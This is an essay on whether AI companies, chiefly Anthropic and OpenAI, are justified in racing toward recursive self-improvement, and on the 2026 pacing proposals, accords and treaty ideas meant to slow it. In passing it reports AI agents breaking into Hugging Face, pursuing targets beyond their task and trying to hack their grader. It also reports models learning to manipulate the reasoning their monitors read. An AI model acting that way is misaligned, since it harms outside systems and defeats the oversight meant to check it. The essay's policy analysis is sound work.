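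Some philosophers don't accept "it made no difference" as an excuse, even when it is true. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made him worse off, given the other, but together they killed him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion in *Complicity* (2000) by considering the bombing of Dresden. So many planes took part that no single crew's bombs mattered much, but Kutz holds that people are accountable for a harm they knowingly join in causing, whether or not their contribution changed the result.

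If both neighbours in the flammable house light candles and it burns down, on Parfit's view both acted wrongly, because the house would still be standing if neither had lit one.

This implies that the companies ought to stop together, but it is less helpful to one company whose rivals refuse. A doctor may reasonably work in a cruel prison because the prisoners would suffer more without her. She takes part in something bad but has a justification. A company could say the same about the AI race, but it would then have to show that it does enough good to justify taking part, and could no longer defend itself by saying that its participation makes no difference.

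Glover also considers fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, while someone who doesn't vote leaves the other voters no worse off, so Glover sees less wrong in not voting. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, replies that a person who cares about fairness will think it wrong to shirk even when nobody else has to do more. A company that stays out of an AI pause is like the person who stops pushing, because each company that keeps building makes the pause harder for those who join. AI companies therefore don't need to settle the disagreement about voting.

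### Why the replacement may not come

Steps 1 and 2 often fail as predictions, because the replacement may be slower or more careful, or may never appear. Suppose your system carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and a careless rival's would carry 15 percent. If the rival is certain to take your place, building is safer than refusing. If the rival takes your place with probability *p*, refusing carries a risk of 15*p* percent, so building is safer only if *p* is above two-thirds.

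People are also poor at noticing when the other builder has dropped out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left. Hardly any of his colleagues left, though many had joined for the same reason.

Replacement is often partial, too. If a researcher refuses a job, the company may hire someone else, but that person usually leaves another job in the same field, and the company may have to pay more. Higher pay attracts some new people to the field and leads companies to hire slightly fewer. If hiring and the supply of researchers respond equally strongly to pay, one refusal shrinks the field by about half a researcher. The field stays the same size only if companies would hire the same number of people regardless of pay.

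A more basic problem is that a new AI company usually doesn't replace anyone. Suppose three companies are each building RSI, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 27 percent. If a fourth company joins with a risk of only 5 percent, the total rises to 31 percent. The newcomer lowers the total only if it also gets the others to reduce their risk, in this case from 10 percent each to below about 8.5 percent. If it makes them hurry, the total rises further.

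The argument is also available to everyone. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 several of its staff left to start Anthropic, which they thought would be safer. Each group may have been sincere, but they can't all have been right that they were the safest, and as a result Google had two more competitors.

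Glover similarly worried that if people widely believed harmful acts are fine when they make no difference, they would use this belief to excuse many acts that do make a difference. He discusses the idea that the principle might therefore have to be kept secret among the few who could apply it properly. An AI company can't keep it secret, because it has to explain to its staff, investors and the public why it is building something it fears.

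### Anthropic's "race to the top"

The forum commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". The company makes the stronger form of the replaceability argument, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their systems, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

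He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". He means that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and use competition to spread them, not that it should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices if they want the same staff and customers.

Amodei's main evidence is about hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the examples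 Amodei gave in October, which include:

- supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular
- filtering requests about biology very strictly
- delaying the release of Mythos
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

These choices are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, since companies rarely give up money to keep up a pretence. They are much weaker evidence that its strategy works. A sacrifice by Anthropic makes the world safer only if it reduces a danger directly, as the biology filters may, or changes what rivals do. The hiring story is about rivals, but Amodei names no company or practice, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

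There is some public evidence that rivals have followed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies in autumn 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

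Amodei admits the strategy has a "real tension". He thinks the race to the top works better for a company that is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's two arguments are hard to reconcile at full strength. The calculated bet depends on powerful AI arriving whatever Anthropic does, but the race to the top requires other companies to respond strongly to its choices. If they copy its safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, they will presumably try to match its speed for the same reason. Anthropic could still be right that it affects their safety practices more than their speed, but it can't assume that it has no effect on their speed.

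### The statement and the resignation

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

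Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers support their position by charging that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage, in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include Nobel laureates, several well-known moral philosophers and Kutz, whose book on complicity is directly relevant.

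The second charge matters most for Amodei's argument because, if other companies copy Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to withdraw one. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

But the statement doesn't refute the replaceability argument. A company can consistently warn that something is dangerous and still build it, if it thinks others would otherwise build something worse. To show that Anthropic is doing wrong, its critics need to show either that the world would be safer without it or that it shouldn't take part even if the world would be no safer. The statement does neither, and its signatories would probably disagree with each other about both. They include the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible, the heads of groups that want to pause it, and people who run other AI companies.

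Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, says in its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that if Anthropic is serious, it should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws that make its competitors stop too. The laws matter because they would keep a competitor from building it in Anthropic's place.

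Two months earlier, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on training new models, had resigned from Anthropic. Thompson writes that Coxon had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Amodei's argument relies on recruits like him. In a post about his resignation, Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". He said of Anthropic that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the post and points out that Coxon was describing Anthropic's founding argument and leaving because of it.

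Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his equity had vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he was two months short of vesting. That is some evidence of sincerity, as Anthropic's sacrifices are. However, he had been at the company only briefly and worked on making models more capable, not on safety, so his colleagues' reactions are more informative than his own experience. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and said that the company was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

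Coxon's labour may have been almost entirely replaceable, because Anthropic could hire someone else to train its models, but that doesn't mean he achieved nothing. More than 100 million people saw his posts within about a day, other employees said publicly what they had mostly said in private, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. This is the kind of spiral Glover had in mind. But if the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less worried, and the company may become less careful.

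### Should a worried person work there?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice to Coxon's and joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the world as it is. He thinks the good things the company is unusually likely to do outweigh its part in speeding up the race, although he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

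Carlsmith also argues that whether a company is good for the world doesn't settle whether a particular job there is justified. Someone might reasonably do safety work at a company that does more harm than good, like the doctor in the prison. Conversely, a job could make the world worse even at a company that is good for it. Carlsmith's reasoning is therefore a stronger defense of working to make Claude safer than of working to make it more capable, as Coxon did. The two kinds of work aren't fully separate, because safer models are easier to sell and the income pays for larger ones.

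Carlsmith worries that working at Anthropic might distort his views, because of the money and because his colleagues would agree with each other. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, thinks this happened to him. He joined in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and left in 2026. He believes Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and that this is part of the problem. If you are sure your company is the most responsible one, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and almost any compromise that does so looks justified.

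According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each step may have been reasonable given the one before, but a company that would have rejected the last step at the beginning has reason to check how it got there.

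He also notices that Anthropic's justification for racing depends on distrust. The better it thinks of OpenAI, the less reason it has to race against OpenAI, so its staff have a motive to think badly of OpenAI. This could make it harder for rivals to stop together, because that depends on how much they trust each other.

### Does Anthropic speed up AI more than it makes it safer?

Suppose Anthropic's existence brings superintelligence forward by *t* years, and that safety research would have removed a fraction *d* of the remaining risk in each of those years. Suppose also that Anthropic's research and example cut the risk by a fraction *s*. Its existence then lowers the risk only if

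*s* > 1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*.

| Superintelligence arrives earlier by | Research removes 10% of the risk a year | Research removes 50% of the risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 29% |
| 1 year | 10% | 50% |
| 2 years | 19% | 75% |

The figures in the table show how much safer Anthropic has to make AI to make up for the lost time. They don't count the people faster medical research would save, and Anthropic also does some of the research that *d* measures, but they do show what the two sides disagree about.

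They also create a difficulty for Amodei. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which means *d* is large. But the larger *d* is, the more harm Anthropic does by bringing superintelligence forward. His view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little gives him a partial answer. If he is right, Anthropic may have done little harm by speeding up development then, but it could be doing a great deal of harm now.

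Nobody has measured *t*. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on RSI, and helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on Claude's output. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate doesn't cover how fast other developers would be moving without Anthropic.

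Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a race began anyway. This suggests that others would move quickly even if one company held back, which supports step 1 of the replaceability argument, at least for a chatbot that several companies could build. RSI is harder, and fewer companies at the frontier could replace one that held back.

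What Anthropic would do with a lead also matters. CA23 interprets the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then spending its lead on safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. Anthropic's recent decision to delay a training run by at least six weeks is some evidence that it is willing to fall behind, though it doesn't show what the company would do if a rival were about to achieve RSI.

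Closing Anthropic now would also differ from never having founded it, because its researchers could join its rivals and people would still know its methods. Someone could consistently think that Anthropic should never have been founded but should now carry on, or that founding it was right but it should now stop automating its own research.

Anthropic could take that last course without closing, by letting its rivals get ahead while it continued to publish safety research and support regulation. After a White House agreement on superintelligence this autumn, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei now accepts that it could have handled that remark better. In a footnote to his November essay, he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Perhaps the most important question in the dispute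 is how much less. If a company in third place keeps most of its influence, Anthropic could give up much of its speed with little harm to safety, and its main reason for staying in front would be commercial.

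## What has been done to slow down, and has it worked?

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model for at least six weeks. This is the most concrete result of nearly four years of attempts to slow AI. No law or treaty limits how fast anyone may build self-improving AI, and companies' voluntary measures have probably delayed it by a few weeks at most.

A failed attempt to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI) supports the view that RSI is inevitable only if people really tried to make the attempt work. So for each attempt we need to know whom it bound, who could check compliance, and what anyone did as a result.

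### A letter and a promise

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. No company paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that summer. According to *What's Happening Now* (2026), the letter got enormous press coverage and made essentially no difference to the pace of development.

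The letter was not binding, and most of its signatories had no training runs to stop. Its failure shows that asking developers to stop is not enough, but few people had expected a request alone to work.

Anthropic's commitment that September looked much stronger. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. But the promise bound only Anthropic, and Anthropic decided whether the condition had been met. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause, and nobody outside it had the power to enforce the original terms.

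I think this episode shows the weakness of promises that a company can rewrite, more than it shows that if even Anthropic couldn't keep such a promise, nobody could. A company will feel the most pressure to rewrite its commitment just when the commitment becomes hard to keep. Nine months after this episode, Anthropic delayed a training run although no promise required it to.

### Asking for a brake

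In June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development, though they were not proposing to use it yet. They argued that one company stopping alone would mainly change who was in the lead, and that a credible joint pause would also need prior agreement on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

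They left those three questions open and promised research and meetings to help answer them. Their model was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. They noted that such arrangements took decades to build, and that there isn't that much time to build one for AI.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's warning was "a genuine call to slow down". An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, praised the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology. OpenAI argued in its own report on 4 June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. That is sensible,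 but it left every company free to carry on until governments acted, and the American government was then asking only for voluntary cybersecurity tests.

The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which popularised the term *pacing*, meaning slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they too stopped short of asking anyone to slow down. Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. Still, the companies can't build RSI without people like these, so it matters that so many of them want a way to slow it down.

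Pachocki went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". One reason was that OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at working without it.

He made three proposals:

- Companies should slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards.
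- Voluntary policies like Anthropic's should become mandatory standards that a company must meet before it continues, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.
- Governments should make international coordination a top priority.

He didn't say when the first slowdown should happen or how to tell when one was due. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. He says OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Each company could give the same reason for as long as the others kept going.

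Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI has paused some training at least once, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the pause was a response to an accident, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

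### Amodei's three steps

A week after Pachocki's essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a pause pointless because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He had since changed his mind for two reasons. From about the summer of 2026, AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. The agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them.

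Amodei's reasons are consistent, but the timing also suits his company. A slowdown in 2023 would have helped keep OpenAI ahead, whereas by September 2026, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning. This is a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
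2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down by itself but matters because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. No law stops the company from asking them to leave. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay, but praising it doesn't commit them to anything.

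Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. If three carmakers agreed to release no new models for a year, prosecutors would suspect a cartel, and an agreement among AI companies to slow down would look similar to them. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

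American antitrust law generally requires proof that competitors agreed, and saying similar things in public is not by itself an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting. If a law required all the companies to slow down, they wouldn't need to agree with each other, so the legal problem is much worse for a voluntary pause than for a compulsory one.

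### An accord and a hotline

On 29 September the leaders of six companies went to the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
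- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves room for laws later. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could honour the accord in full and still move as fast as it can. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

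The first two layers and the fourth are inside the company, and they work only if its leaders act on what they hear. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other people's systems. The remaining layer is the outside auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them. But the question is fair, because without a common standard a company can shop around for a lenient auditor.

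The same month, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was useful in later emergencies, but it did not reduce their nuclear arsenals. An AI hotline could likewise stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other, but it would not stop either from building such a system.

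### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models, and the government may block a model that is too dangerous, even one that a company uses only internally.
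3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full RSI.
5. The government must be able to hold back models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

These would require much of what the accord leaves voluntary. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. The principles are not currently binding. Michael Parekh, in his newsletter (2026), points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may help a bill advance, but Trump has resisted new AI rules and could veto it.

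Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without a law requiring them. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay isn't over yet, and Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

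Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures will gain. In the group's computer model of AI progress, better AI speeds up AI research. The group runs the model many times under different assumptions, with and without a given restriction, and compares when AI reaches certain milestones. It estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

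The number is so small because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. During those six weeks, its staff and their AI agents can keep finding better methods and then use them in January.

The waiting period has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up:

| Restriction | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
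| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The second row shows the version Amodei wants written into law. Lifland assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. If the law covered only "significantly" better models, as Amodei suggests, a company could improve its models in steps too small to count.

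A simple calculation shows why a 14-day wait costs less than 14 days. While Anthropic waits, its researchers still have the previous model. Suppose that the new model would make research *x* times as fast as the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 14/*x* days with the new one, so the wait loses them

14 × (1 − 1/*x*) days.

They lose 2.8 days if the new model would make research 25 percent faster, and seven days if it would double the speed. A good feature of this speed limit is that the loss recurs with each new model and is greatest when each one is a big advance on the last, as would happen in an intelligence explosion.

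Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions, and no one can check them against experience. The model depends on its makers' judgement about how much AI speeds up research. The figures also describe the effect on the leading company, so if another company reaches full RSI first, Anthropic's wait will hardly matter.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That description and the figure of two or three days may both be right. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week pause could halve its lead but barely change when the world gets dangerous AI. A company that slows down alone bears most of the burden and gets very little of the delay it wants, which is why Favaro and Clark wanted everyone to slow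 down together.

The episode is mixed evidence for the claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. A company in a close race chose to lose ground, so competition does leave some choice. But the sacrifice was very small, and we don't know whether the company would make one ten times as large.

### What a binding agreement would need

Lifland wants much more. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the United States could manage alone without losing its lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

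One of the drafts he recommends for such a deal, published in November 2025, is a full treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. The draft acknowledges that the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, but it is specific enough to show what an agreement would have to contain.

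An agreement to slow down needs a line that everyone can recognise. A ban on all recursive self-improvement would be too broad, because self-improvement comes in degrees and nobody wants to stop companies from using models to filter data or speed up the arithmetic on their chips. Amodei's fifth principle would require better safety for more capable models, but experts would argue about every case. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors can at least measure.

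The draft treaty also sets its limit by computing power, forbidding training runs of more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 took. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, then in five years a run at the cap could match one that needs about 180 times as much computation today. The treaty would therefore also forbid research into more efficient training. This ban is the treaty's weakest point, because inspectors can't track ideas that fit in a notebook.

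To verify an agreement to slow down, governments could track advanced chips from the few factories that make them and require owners to keep them in registered buildings that inspectors may enter. Outsiders can see a large site but not what its chips are doing, so inspectors would also need equipment on the machines or access to the records. Favaro and Clark distinguish detecting that someone has broken an agreement from verifying that everyone is keeping it, and they think even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

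The penalties must also be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company can gain $10 billion by secretly ignoring a waiting period, and inspectors catch one violation in five. If the company keeps its gain even when it is caught, only a fine of more than $50 billion would deter it. If inspectors catch four in five, a fine just above $12.5 billion is enough. Better inspection therefore matters a great deal, because few governments would impose the larger fine. Nobody can fine a nuclear power, so a treaty would have to rely on threats such as cutting off trade or chips, which the other members might be reluctant to carry out.

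No measure in force today combines a clear limit, a way to check compliance, and penalties for violations. The accord has auditors but no speed limit or penalties. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a fairly clear limit that embedded evaluators could check, but the only penalty for breaking it would be damage to the company's reputation.

### Too weak, or a gift to the leaders?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that slowing down is the wrong response. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate.

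He then supposes that getting from the start of RSI to a decisive level of capability would take six more generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and by the calculation above the actual delay would be shorter. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, another month or two is unlikely to be enough. But the fog comparison holds only if the driver learns nothing on the way, and Amodei would say that researchers are learning a great deal about alignment from current models. If he is right, going slower for longer has some value, though researchers can learn very little in 14 days.

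Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the legislative proposals but thinks Amodei has to believe that careful management can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If even the industry's best practices are inadequate, persuading every company to adopt them will not be enough.

The opposite complaint is that pacing goes too far and that Anthropic will profit from it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that Anthropic can afford to comply with complicated rules and a ten-person start-up cannot, so the rules would be barriers to entry. This is often true of regulation. But a ten-person start-up can't afford to train a frontier model either, and a law could apply only to companies that spend, say, a billion dollars on training. The objection is stronger for a large company that is a year behind.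 A speed limit that applied equally to everyone at the frontier would make it harder to overtake the leaders, unless followers could catch up before the limit applied to them.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Sacks makes the most influential objection in Washington. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He says it would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

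*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American models, and the methods and models available for them to steal would be less advanced.

How much time this buys depends on two numbers. Let *L* be the American lead, in months, and let *f* be the share of China's progress that depends on American progress. If the United States cuts its speed by some fraction, China's speed falls by *f* times that fraction. The United States can then delay the frontier, before China catches up, by a total of

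*L*/(1 − *f*) months.

The United States would gain the same total delay by slowing slightly for a long time as by stopping completely, because slowing more gains time faster but also uses up its lead over China faster. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China's progress were wholly independent of America's, the United States could gain at most 6 to 12 months. If 40 percent of China's progress depended on American progress, that maximum would rise to 10 to 20 months.

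The formula is crude, since it treats progress as steady and ignores China's shortage of chips, and nobody has measured *f*. But it explains much of the disagreement. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which the United States might be able to get by itself. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would require China to slow down too. Sacks is right that slowing down would use up the lead, but the best reason to have a lead may be to use some of it for safety.

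Sacks's prediction that China won't accept constraints is harder to assess. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that developers should ensure AI always remains under human control, and it supported international cooperation on risks. But it holds that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold other countries back. It does not propose that anyone slow down. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments can therefore reach at least a simple agreement about AI, though this one did not provide for inspectors.

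A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which doesn't speak for the Chinese government, studied Anthropic's call for a verified pause and concluded that such a pause could work only if both the United States and China took part. The centre also saw the call as part of a story about safety that Anthropic had long been building for its own purposes.

Under Amodei's third step, China would cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting China's supply of advanced chips. American officials see the restrictions as protecting a lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind. China's government opposes them as unilateral. It might accept limits that applied equally to both countries, but it has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it permanently behind the United States.
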